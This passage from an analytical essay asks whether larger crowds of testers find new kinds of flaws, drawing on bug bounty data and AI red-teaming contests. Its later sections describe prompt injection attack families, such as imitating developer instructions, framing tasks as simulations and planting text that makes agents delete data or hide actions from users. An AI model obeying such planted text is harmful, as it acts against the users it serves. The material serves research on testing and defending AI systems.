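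The exponent of 1.10 is weaker support for the diversity argument than it seems. Maillart and colleagues describe their count as researchers "enrolled" in a programme, but their data consist of paid rewards, so the count apparently includes only people who earned at least one and leaves out those who searched and found nothing. Since every researcher in the count comes with at least one bug, the exponent will tend to be near 1 even if most extra searchers find nothing. For example, if quadrupling the number of people who search only doubled the number who find something, bugs would grow as the number of searchers to the power 0.55, but the published fit would still show 1.10.

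The data also exclude unpaid duplicate reports. The count of distinct bugs is still correct, but the work that went into those reports is missing, as is anyone who submitted only those reports, so the data can't show how much the searchers overlapped.

The fit also doesn't control for company size. A company with hundreds of web services probably has more bugs than a company with one app, and probably attracts more researchers. Bugs and researchers would then rise together across programmes even if adding people to any one programme turned up few extra bugs. Maillart and colleagues do allow for each organisation's web traffic and average bounty, but in a separate analysis of how new programmes affect old ones.

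Even the small excess over 1 may arise only because a few researchers find far more bugs than the rest. A small programme may have none of these researchers, while a large one probably has several, so the typical yield per person could rise with the size of the crowd for this reason alone. Maillart and colleagues suggest instead that researchers attract and influence one another, setting off cascades of discoveries.

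The decline over time is also hard to interpret because the number of people searching changes as a programme ages. In months when other organisations launched programmes, existing ones received fewer reports, about 1.2 fewer for each launch in the simplest version of the analysis. Some of the decline must therefore come from researchers leaving rather than bugs becoming harder to find. Lohn and Jackson's exponent for bounty participants is also about 0.4, but it applies to attempts, so a decline over calendar time doesn't confirm it.

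Walshe and Simpson examined 212 HackerOne programmes about three years later in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*. They report that discoveries continue at a relatively constant rate after the initial release, and illustrate this with six programmes. This may not contradict Maillart and colleagues, since a t^(−0.4) curve falls by only about 9% between a programme's fourth and fifth years. Websites also change constantly, which gives researchers new code to search.

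A minority of testers also submits most of the reports. Walshe and Simpson found that HackerOne's 100 leading users had submitted 40,690 of almost 72,000 reports, and the top five had submitted nearly a tenth. Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues (2021), in *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, found a similar pattern in open-source software. They identified 2,193 people and organisations that had reported 4,756 vulnerabilities in Linux, Mozilla's programs, the Apache web server and the programming language PHP. About 20% of them made about 80% of the reports.

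But first-time reporters still supplied a significant part of each year's total in all four projects, and the most productive reporters specialised in particular projects and types of vulnerability. The diversity argument depends on this specialisation, which means that one prolific reporter can't simply replace another. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that projects depend both on a dedicated core and on many people who report a flaw or two. Their data omit everyone who looked and found nothing, so a project can't use the data to work out how many people it must attract to gain one new reporter.

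### Files that many developers changed

Other researchers have tested Raymond's law by asking whether code that many people work on is more secure. *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (Meneely, 2011) describes a study of the Linux kernel as used in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. The study covers 10,454 files that developers had changed in the 16 months of work leading up to that version. Of the files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% later needed a security fix, compared with 2.9% of the rest.

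Few files were heavily shared, and they accounted for only 9.5% of the vulnerable files. In *Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law and software security*, Meneely and Williams (2010) extended the analysis from Linux to PHP and the network analyser Wireshark. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to have a vulnerability as other files.

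These results don't refute Raymond, because the developers were writing code, and every change can add a flaw. The vulnerable Linux files had gone through 14.2 changes on average, compared with 4.0 for the others. Newcomers seem to add more risk. In *When a patch goes bad*, Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013) traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the changes that introduced them. A change was twice as likely to have introduced a vulnerability if its author was new to the code.

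Another limit of the Linux study is that Meneely could count only known vulnerabilities. If many people work on a file and notice its flaws, the file will look worse than one that nobody has examined, even if both started with the same number of flaws. Raymond's law therefore also predicts more known vulnerabilities in files that many people work on.

Code review comes closer to isolating the effect of having more people read the code, since reviewers read a change before the project accepts it. Meneely, Rodriguez Tejeda and colleagues (2014) analysed 159,254 reviews in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. However, files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in reviews of earlier security fixes.

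Difficult or dangerous code probably attracts more reviewers, so the first result doesn't show that reviewers do harm. The second suggests that a reviewer's experience matters more than adding another reviewer. As in the earlier example, most additional reviewers may have almost no chance of recognising a security flaw, while a few have a good chance.

### Heartbleed and OpenBSD

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, is the usual counterexample to Raymond's law. Many websites use the OpenSSL library for encryption. At the end of 2011, its developers accepted a change that failed to check the length of a request. Attackers could use the mistake to read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012, and the flaw became public in April 2014.

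OpenSSL's source code was open to everyone, but hardly anyone was examining it for flaws like Heartbleed. Jim Zemlin, then executive director of the Linux Foundation, said of the major open-source flaws of 2014 that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". Millions of people relied on OpenSSL without ever trying to find a flaw in it. Heartbleed is therefore good evidence that users and potential readers shouldn't be counted as testers, but weaker evidence about what happens when many people search.

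OpenBSD's developers are known for auditing their operating system's code for security. *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, traced the vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years. It found that 62% were already in the code at the start of the period, and that the median lifetime of these older flaws was at least 2.6 years. But reports of them became less frequent over time, which is roughly what one would expect if repeated auditing works but old flaws take a long time to surface.

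### How often two searchers find the same flaw

A second person searching the same program is probably worth adding if the two seldom find the same flaws, but will mostly produce duplicates if their findings usually overlap. Researchers have measured this overlap, partly because governments that keep flaws secret for their own use want to know whether somebody else will find them.

In the 2017 RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied about 200 exploits (working methods of attack) for flaws that were not publicly known when the exploits were acquired. They estimated that within a year, outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mainly in browsers and mobile software. They estimated that at least two parties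 independently find 15% to 20% of such vulnerabilities within a year.

The two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws from a private group that had selected them for use, and counted a rediscovery only if it became public. Herr, Schneier and Morris relied heavily on duplicate reports to software makers whose products attract many bounty hunters. An organiser therefore has no single rediscovery rate to apply to a new system.

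In *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs*, Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues (2021) collected 21,422 security reports on Chromium from 2008 to 2021 and found that others later rediscovered about 10% of the issues. Ozment's earlier estimate from Microsoft's security bulletins was 7.69%, but it was based on only 14 rediscovered vulnerabilities.

In Chromium, second reports tended to come soon after the first. Sivagnanam and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that the chance of rediscovery was about 2% on the first day and about 0.2% on the tenth. They counted only issues whose fix Google had not yet released, so patches alone don't explain the decline. One likely reason is that easy flaws are reported again quickly, so those not yet rediscovered are mostly hard to find. Searchers may also look in the same places at the same time when a new tool or piece of code appears. Heartbleed may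 be an example. Nobody reported it for two years, and then a Google researcher and engineers at the security firm Codenomicon found it independently within weeks of each other.

Issues that Google rated critical were more likely to receive a second report than less severe ones, so severe flaws were not necessarily the ones that only one person could find. Perhaps more people looked for severe flaws, since the rewards for them are usually larger.

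The Chromium data also show that Google's staff and outsiders found different kinds of flaws. Among flaws of a known type in finished releases, memory buffer errors made up 43% of those that Google's staff found by hand, but only 22% of those that outsiders found. Outsiders reported relatively more user interface problems, and fewer of their finds were of high severity. Some of this reflects who had access to which versions and tools, but the difference persisted when Sivagnanam and colleagues looked only at the releases that ordinary users receive.

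Sivagnanam and colleagues identified 170 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. These differed from the outsiders' other finds in the type of flaw and the parts of the browser affected, though the evidence on type is thin because only 31 of the 170 had a recorded type. Still, a varied crowd can miss the flaws that matter to attackers if its members all look where rewards are easiest to earn.

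### AI searches of much-read code

In 2026, AI models searched some of the same open-source programs that people and fuzzers had been examining for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview. In OpenBSD, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The flaw entered the code in 1998 and was still there long after Ozment and Schechter finished their study.

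The model also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in the video software FFmpeg, one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Triggering it requires a video frame quite unlike any in normal use. A fuzzer that alters ordinary videos at random would almost never produce such a frame, but someone who reads the code can work out that it would cause trouble. The flaw was deep in the sense that ordinary search would rarely find it, though it was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

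The searches combined a new method with many attempts. In each run, the model could read the source code, propose a possible weakness and test for it on the running program. Anthropic ran its search of OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and found the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

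Comparing models helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of the number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it produced from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control of the program. Two earlier Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each got about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers and one in tier 3. Mythos Preview got 595 in the lowest tiers, a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5. Since the number of runs was the same, extra runs can't explain the difference. But the grades depend on how much damage a model can do with a flaw as well as on whether it finds one, and one run of a newer model may involve more work than one run of an older model.

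Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. On benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI found the gain in discovery much harder to establish. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so spending rose while the model improved. Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE, which found that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a whole codebase, but this suggests that earlier models might have found some of them if people had paid for the search.

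The result for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was much more modest. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that a scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had already scanned curl, and Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced issues than those tools had. The earlier tools may have been nearly as good at finding flaws, or curl may have had few left. One scan can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way a new searcher adds less once similar searchers have been through the code.

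A new kind of tester, rather than more testers, probably explains the discovery of the old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, because people and fuzzers had searched for many years without finding them. Nobody has yet determined how much of the overall surge in reported vulnerabilities comes from the new kind of tester and how much from having more testers. That would take a test in which older and newer models search the same unfamiliar code on equal budgets, and people check the reports without knowing which model wrote them.

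Human direction may be part of the new method too. Early adopters told Axios that their results still depended on people directing the models and validating what they found (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). Carlini and colleagues report that the model found almost all of its vulnerabilities without human help after the first prompt, but people had designed the procedure. A thousand copies of one model are closer to one tester making many attempts than to a thousand varied testers, so the team told each copy to concentrate on a different file to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times.

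These searches found many new flaws, but apparently few new kinds of flaw. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, according to Epoch AI, yet the model found no entirely new class of vulnerability in Mozilla's software. Stenberg similarly said that AI tools in general had, in his experience, so far found new instances of familiar errors.

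## What AI red-teaming contests have found

In a red-teaming contest, many people attack the same AI models for prizes. These contests are the closest thing to a direct test of what a crowd finds. Organisers usually report how many attempts succeeded, and often how many tasks participants broke, but seldom how the number of techniques grew as people joined. These counts can grow at very different rates, as in the invented contest where doubling the number of testers doubled the successful prompts but revealed only one more technique.

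### The first crowds

In one of the first large studies of this kind, published in 2022, Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to get harmful replies from language models. The workers made almost 39,000 attacks, and about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks.

In 2023, the contest HackAPrompt collected more than 600,000 prompts from about 2,800 people, who tried to make a model abandon its task and print a set phrase. Its organisers listed 29 techniques and described one as new. In that technique, the attacker uses up so much of the model's text limit that it has room for little except the phrase. That August, 2,244 people attacked eight models in 50-minute sessions at DEF CON.

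HackAPrompt suggests that a crowd can find a new technique. But the published accounts of these three exercises don't show how the number of techniques grew with the number of people, so an organiser can't tell from them whether a tenth of the crowd would have found nearly as much.

### LLMail-Inject and its repeated prompts

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants sent emails, one at a time, to a simulated email assistant and tried to make it send a message that its user had not asked for. The attacker's goal hardly changed, but the organisers varied the model, the defences and how the assistant chose which emails to read. Each of the 40 combinations counted as a separate task.

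In the main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 621 people in 292 teams made 370,724 submissions, of which 3,018 (0.8%) succeeded.

Participants made 461,640 submissions over the main phase and a later second phase, but wrote only 208,095 different prompts. Some of this repetition was sensible, because a prompt that beat one defence might beat another, one of the two models could answer the same prompt differently each time, and the organisers didn't penalise extra tries.

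Many of the supposedly different prompts were also near-copies. One of the leading teams wrote a template and had a language model produce variants of it. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey that sorts prompt injections into classes, leaves LLMail-Inject out of its main collection because near-duplicate templates would dominate any count of how common each class is.

Teams also reused what they learned from one task to the next. Teams that eventually got past a detector called Prompt Shield averaged 157 tries before their first success with the first way of choosing emails, and between 46 and 55 with the other three. The drop was smaller and less regular against a language model acting as a judge, where the average fell from 677 to 225 and then rose again to more than 500. The number of tries varied greatly between teams, but a team that has broken one task can often break similar ones in fewer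 tries, so the number of tasks broken can rise without a new idea.

The second phase, in March and April 2025, came closer than most contests to requiring new attacks, because the organisers blocked known attacks from the main phase and paraphrases of them. The success rate fell to 0.3%, or 306 of 90,916 submissions, and nobody beat all the defences combined on the more robust model, GPT-4o-mini.

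Besides adding the blocklist, the organisers improved the detectors, removed certain formatting markers that leading teams had relied on, and used only two of the four ways of choosing emails. Their figures don't separate the effect of the blocklist from the effects of these changes, so they don't show that most of the earlier successes came from old tricks.

The crowd did find attacks that earlier tests had mostly overlooked. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that most previous work assumed a prompt injection would contain an explicit instruction. Because the detectors often caught explicit instructions, participants turned to plain statements, and many of these worked. In one case, the task description from the contest's website worked as an attack. The defences seem to have pushed participants towards this kind of attack, which a larger crowd might never have needed against an undefended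 model.

### The 2025 AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge

The largest of these contests by number of attempts took place from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The AI security company Gray Swan ran it, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

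The targets were AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as databases, calendars and shops. In each of 44 tasks, an agent had a job, a set of rules and simulated tools, and participants tried to make it break a particular rule. In one task, they had to get an agent working as a medical clerk to disclose another patient's records. In another, they planted text in a listing of local events to make a calendar assistant delete everything in its user's calendar for the year. New tasks appeared each week, and participants could not see the models' names.

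About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues also report average success rates of 27.1% for prompt injections and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. These rates are presumably higher because they are calculated per user session, which can include several attempts.

Participants broke every task on every model, so a larger crowd could not have raised the number of tasks broken. They also did so repeatedly. When Zou and colleagues built a test set from the contest, they kept up to five high-quality attacks for each combination of task and model, and ended up with 4,700 of a possible 4,840 (44 tasks × 22 models × 5 attacks). Their paper doesn't show when participants broke the last task, so it's unclear whether 200 people would have been enough or 2,000 were necessary.

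Participants broke all the models and all the tasks with variants of one approach, in which the attacker's text imitates the developer's instructions to the model. One template with a blank for the harmful request broke 58% of the tasks on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on two models from other developers. A participant who fills in that blank 44 times adds many successes and broken tasks to the contest's totals with one idea.

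Zou and colleagues describe most successful attacks as highly tailored to one task and one model. It is still unclear how many different techniques there were, because an attacker can tailor the wording of a familiar trick. The paper's maps of the attacks show clusters that roughly match broad strategies, but it doesn't report the total number of techniques or any figures for individual participants.

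They also replayed the collected attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. One attack per task broke 20% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the model. Ten attacks per task broke nearly all of them on most models. A developer could therefore find many failures in a new model by trying old attacks before recruiting any testers.

Attacks that beat more robust models tended to work on more of the other models, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk that appears to describe the same contest, Zou says 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models. However, the talk mentions 50 agents while the paper counts 22 models, so their figures may not cover exactly the same data.

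### The prompt injection contest published in 2026

Gray Swan's next large contest produced much better evidence about repetition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* ("Indirect" means that the instructions are planted rather than typed by the user.) The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models from nine developers, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

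Participants controlled one piece of text that an agent would read while working for a user, such as a marketing email in an inbox. The agent used tools in 18 of the 41 tasks, wrote code in 15 and operated a computer screen in eight. In most tasks, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then hid it from the user. For example, an attack might have to make an email assistant mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the agent's reply.

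These conditions favoured the attacker, because participants could see the whole conversation before the planted text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers often lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound for this kind of single-message attack.

Participants could see an agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. These successes made up 3.2% of all attempts, including those not submitted. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

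Dziemian and colleagues plotted cumulative successes against attempts and found that successes kept growing for every model. The lines were roughly straight, with no general sign that success was becoming harder.

The number of tasks broken depended much more on the model. The main results cover 37 tasks, because the organisers left out the four from a pilot round. Participants broke all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded in roughly 1,700 of about 19,600 attempts, or about 45 times per task, so nearly all of those successes were on tasks that had already been broken. On Claude Opus 4.5 they succeeded in roughly 60 of about 12,000 attempts and broke only 13 tasks, so more testers could still have broken new ones. The paper gives only the final count for each model, so it isn't clear how quickly the number of broken tasks was still rising when the contest ended.

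### How successes can rise without new techniques

If participants keep making the same mix of attempts against an unchanged model, each attempt has the same average chance of success. The total number of successes then rises in proportion to the number of attempts, however many techniques the participants use.

The earlier system with six failures, whose odds ran from one in 10 to one in 1,000,000, illustrates the difference:

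| Attempts | Expected successes | Different failures found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 111 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 11,111 | 4.7 |

Successes rise tenfold from each row to the next, but almost all of them repeat the most common failure. A straight-line rise in a contest's successes therefore shows that participants can still make the AI fail, but gives almost no information about whether they are finding new ways to do it.

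The contest's method of removing duplicates has little effect on this. Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack only if its text was identical to an earlier one against the same model and task. An attack therefore counted as new if a tester changed a single character or used it on another task. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that automated attack tools can inflate their totals in a similar way.

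Some of the lines also bend upwards. Suppose participants succeed in 2% of their first 5,000 attempts against a model, for 100 successes. One of them then finds a technique that works 10% of the time, and everyone uses it for the next 5,000 attempts. They gain another 500 successes, and the line becomes five times as steep. A single discovery, used repeatedly, can therefore make the total rise much faster even if the crowd has not become more inventive.

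Something like this probably happened in the contest. The lines for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL 235B and SecAlign 70B became steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective strategies and were reapplying them. They also report that sharp bends in the lines for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 coincided with the discovery of templates that worked widely.

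A bend could have other causes. A successful participant may have moved to that model, or the organisers may have released easier tasks. The published lines combine all participants and tasks, so they don't show whether either happened. Plotting the same lines with one family of attacks removed would help.

### From 150,000 tags to 27 strategies

Dziemian and colleagues tried to count techniques. They had a language model label each submitted attack with up to eight strategies, which produced more than 150,000 labels. A clustering program put labels with similar descriptions into nearly 1,000 groups, and a language model named each group after reading ten examples. Another model then condensed the groups into a short list, which the researchers checked by hand. The final list had 27 strategies, including fake error messages, claims of urgency and invented conversations.

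The number 27 depends on how the attacks were grouped, so it is not strong evidence that this huge number of attacks contained only 27 ideas. The clustering used K-means, which requires someone to choose the number of groups in advance, and the later steps were meant to produce a short list. Stopping one step earlier would have produced nearly 1,000 strategies from the same attacks.

Some of the 27 strategies are also very broad. About half of all attempts fall under "argue valid justification", which covers any claim that there is a good reason for the harmful action. An attack's strategy barely helps predict whether it will work, since 24 of the 27 had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Success must have depended mostly on things these labels don't capture, such as the wording, the combination of strategies or the choice of model and task.

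Failures are even harder to count when attacks combine strategies. The average attempt used four strategies, and there are 17,550 ways to choose four from 27. Similarly, the median attack template in the *SoK: PIAtlas* collection combines three techniques. A developer might reasonably call a new combination a new failure if it defeats a defence that stops each strategy separately. But a new combination could also be an old attack with a claim of urgency added.

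This method tends to lose rare techniques, which is its greatest weakness for studying deep failures. If three of the 464 participants had used a very unusual technique, their labels would probably have ended up in a large group with a familiar name. The list is better for describing what most participants did than for finding out whether anyone did something new.

### Four widespread attack families from four people

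In a separate analysis, Dziemian and colleagues looked for attacks that worked across many tasks with only small changes. They turned the text of each successful attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and linked attacks whose numbers were very similar. They kept only the groups that covered at least three tasks, which left five.

| What the attacks do | Attacks | Tasks | Models | Participants |
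|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present the situation as a simulation with a control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Imitate a formal document that replaces the agent's rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Use layout and symbols to make planted rules look important | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Assign the agent an invented ethical setting | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Begin with harmless text and then add the harmful instruction | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

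The attack family with the widest reach broke 21 of the 41 tasks, and one person wrote all of it. Three other people each wrote one of the next three families. These attacks were deep in the sense that they worked on many tasks, and at least these versions of them would have been missing from the contest without those four people.

That seems to favour large crowds, because nobody could have picked out those four people beforehand, or the tester who happened to know an old file format.

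However, the method of grouping attacks into families makes a single author likely. Attacks in the same family had to have nearly identical wording, and two people who independently have the same idea will seldom word it so similarly. The largest family used a common idea, framing a request as a simulation, game or story, which is one of the 27 strategies and appears in 9,263 attempts. One person wrote a particularly effective version of it. The contest didn't test whether a defence against the common trick would also have stopped this version, so it is unclear whether the version counts as a discovery.

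The five families also contain only 117 attacks in total. Most of the 8,648 successes lay outside them, so the families alone can't show that most successes were repeats.

### Fifty busy participants

The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and successes. They made about 4,800 attempts each on average, compared with about 80 for each of the others.

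Dziemian and colleagues describe the leading participants as skilled, but the figures mainly show that they tried more. If the same people led on every measure, which the paper doesn't specify, they made 88% of the attempts and achieved 88% of the successes, so their success rate per attempt was roughly the same as everyone else's. They may have chosen harder targets, though, and some may have been far better than others.

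Anthropic's 2022 study and the bug bounty programmes on HackerOne had a similar imbalance. The number of people who register is therefore a poor measure of how much searching takes place. Another 400 people like the less active participants would have added about 32,000 attempts to this contest, or 12%, which is about as many as seven more people working as hard as the leading 50 would have added.

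These two groups could still find different failures. Four hundred people with 80 attempts each might try many more ideas than seven people with 4,800 each, or they might all try the same well-known prompts and give up. The paper doesn't report which techniques the less active participants used.

### Attacks that transfer between models

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether successful attacks also worked on other models. They collected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and task, and reran each one on the 13 contest models and two others. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, but how often depended heavily on which model they had originally succeeded against.

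Participants had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, with 44 of these attacks. On the other models, they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

One explanation is that the strongest models already resist simple attacks, so any attack that beats them must exploit a weakness that many models share. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped with the analysis, similarly suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the widespread families may stem from a common weakness in how models follow instructions. If this is right, an organiser looking for general failures may learn more from 44 successes against a robust model than from several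 hundred against a weak one.

The evidence for this is weaker than the range of 44% to 81% suggests, because it comes from only 44 attacks. Each attack changes a rate by more than two percentage points, and some may be variants of one another, which would leave fewer than 44 independent tests.

The tasks could also explain part of the difference. All 44 attacks came from tasks that somebody had broken on Opus, and these were probably easier to break than the rest. An attack on an easy task will tend to work on other models even if the attack is nothing special. A fairer comparison would use attacks from strong and weak models on the same tasks.

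Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which Dziemian and colleagues say may have inflated the transfer rates. A single rerun is a noisy test, because many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model where they had first worked.

Even so, the direction of the result is probably right, because Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2025 challenge, with different tasks and mostly different models. But transfer measures only how general a failure is. An attack that works on every model may still exploit a well-known trick, and participants may have found the attack early and many times.

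### Later rounds in 2026

Gray Swan held further rounds of the prompt injection contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection AI, which develops openly available models, used the contest to compare its own model with others. Its account of the contest doesn't give the number of participants or the techniques they used.

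A larger contest, with $300,000 in prizes, began in October 2026 and released new tasks each week until 2 November. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of its results yet, or of how techniques accumulated in the earlier 2026 rounds. These later rounds could be very informative, because models and tasks have changed while some participants have presumably stayed the same. If old attack templates still account for most successes, the problem is that developers aren't fixing known weaknesses, and more testers won't solve it.

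Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. The best participant in the company's first contest, in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking chatbots, but attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up. Gray Swan's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said that keeping them engaged has taken a lot of work.

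A much less formal contest shows that a large number of testers can all fail. Simon Willison (2026) reports that Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a short list of rules against obeying instructions in emails.

That crowd was more than four times as large as the one in the contest published in March, but it made only about 2% as many attempts. At the 0.5% success rate of Opus 4.5 in that contest, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 successes. The newer model, the added rules or the different tasks may explain why there were none. So may the number of attempts per person, which averaged only three. In LLMail-Inject, even the teams that eventually succeeded needed an average of 89 to 506 tries to get past a detector for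 the first time, depending on the detector. Two thousand people who each try their first few ideas may search less widely than a few dozen who keep trying.

### The missing participant curve

A discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct successful techniques against the number of participants, would best answer the question, but none of these contests has produced one. To make one, an analyst would list each participant's successful techniques, put the participants in random order, and count the distinct techniques found by the first participant, the first two, and so on. Averaging these counts over many random orders would show how many new techniques a typical extra participant adds.

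The random order matters because new tasks appear and ideas spread during a contest, so people who join in the last week face different conditions from those who joined in the first. A plot of techniques against time would mix these changes with the effect of having more people.

The contest published in March gives a rough idea of one part of this curve. If a random half of the 464 participants had never joined, each of the four families with a single author would have had a 50% chance of being missed, so the contest would have missed two of them on average. The fifth family, which came from nine people, would almost certainly still have been found. The other half of the participants was therefore well worth having for finding these families, but it may have added nothing to the list of 27 strategies, since the 50 most active participants alone made enough attempts to cover most of that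 short, broad list.

The analyst would therefore have to draw the curve for several ways of grouping attacks. If attacks are grouped into the 27 strategies, the curve can't rise above 27, however inventive later participants are. It would probably keep climbing with the original 150,000 labels, even if everyone were rewording the same few attacks. Grouping by failure class would be the most useful, but someone would have to make repairs and check which attacks each one stops.

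Uneven effort would also complicate the curve. A group of ten people drawn at random from the 464 has about a one in three chance of including none of the 50 most active. A group that includes one of them might find more techniques simply because it made thousands more attempts. Comparing groups that made equal numbers of attempts would help separate the benefit of adding a person from the benefit of more work by the same people.

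Most of the necessary data already exist. Gray Swan shared the full data from the March contest with the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, but published only 95 of the successful attacks. The LLMail-Inject data are public and record which team made each submission and when. Anyone could use them to plot how the number of different attack methods grows as more teams take part. But the goal was almost the same in every task, so the plot would show only how many ways the teams found to achieve that goal.

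## How rewards, instructions and review shape what a crowd reports

A participant curve would depend on a contest's rules as well as its participants, because people search for whatever the rules make worthwhile. Organisers decide what earns money, what the instructions ask for, what a report must contain and which reports to accept. Changing these rules could lead the same crowd to report a handful of new failure classes instead of thousands of repeats.

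### What each reward encourages

Suppose a tester has one hour. Reusing a known template would give 20 successes on 20 different tasks, while looking for a new class of failure would have a 1 in 20 chance of finding one.

| What the organiser pays for | Average earnings from an hour of reuse | Average earnings from an hour of looking for a new class |
|---|---|---|
| Every success, at $5 | $100 | $0.25 |
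| The first break of each task, at $50 | $1,000 if the tasks are unbroken, otherwise nothing | $2.50 |
| The first report of each class, at $1,000 | Nothing | $50, or less if others are looking too |

The last column counts only the first success with the new class. A tester who finds a new class can reuse it, so paying for every success gives testers some reason to look for new techniques, but mainly once the old ones stop working.

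Paying only for the first break of each task removes the reward for repeats. In the contest published in March 2026, this rule would have paid for 37 of the roughly 1,700 successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it favours whoever brings the best template on the first day. It also gives testers no reason to report a second, quite different way of breaking the same task.

Prizes for speed push testers towards tricks they already know, because trying an unfamiliar idea may waste time. Bug bounties have some of this effect, since usually only the first report of a flaw pays. If ten people are equally likely to report a flaw first, each can expect a tenth of the reward on average, so it makes sense to search where few others are looking. But testers often can't tell where that is, and competing to be first also encourages them to report findings before checking them.

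Paying for each new class of failure is closest to what an organiser with a repair budget wants, but someone has to decide where one class ends and the next begins. Testers will argue that their finding is a new class.

People also test models for reasons other than money. In interviews for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), many people who attacked language models said they did it out of curiosity, for fun or because they worried about the harm the models might do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer who uses both hired contractors and a public bounty, and warns that testers may lack motivation. A contractor who earns the same whether or not they find a failure might give up early, and the developer could mistake this for a sign that the system is safe.

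### Walter's experiments with a reward for novelty

An organiser could also measure novelty automatically and pay for it. *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (Walter, 2026), a doctoral dissertation in economics, describes two experiments that tested this. The researchers preregistered both, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

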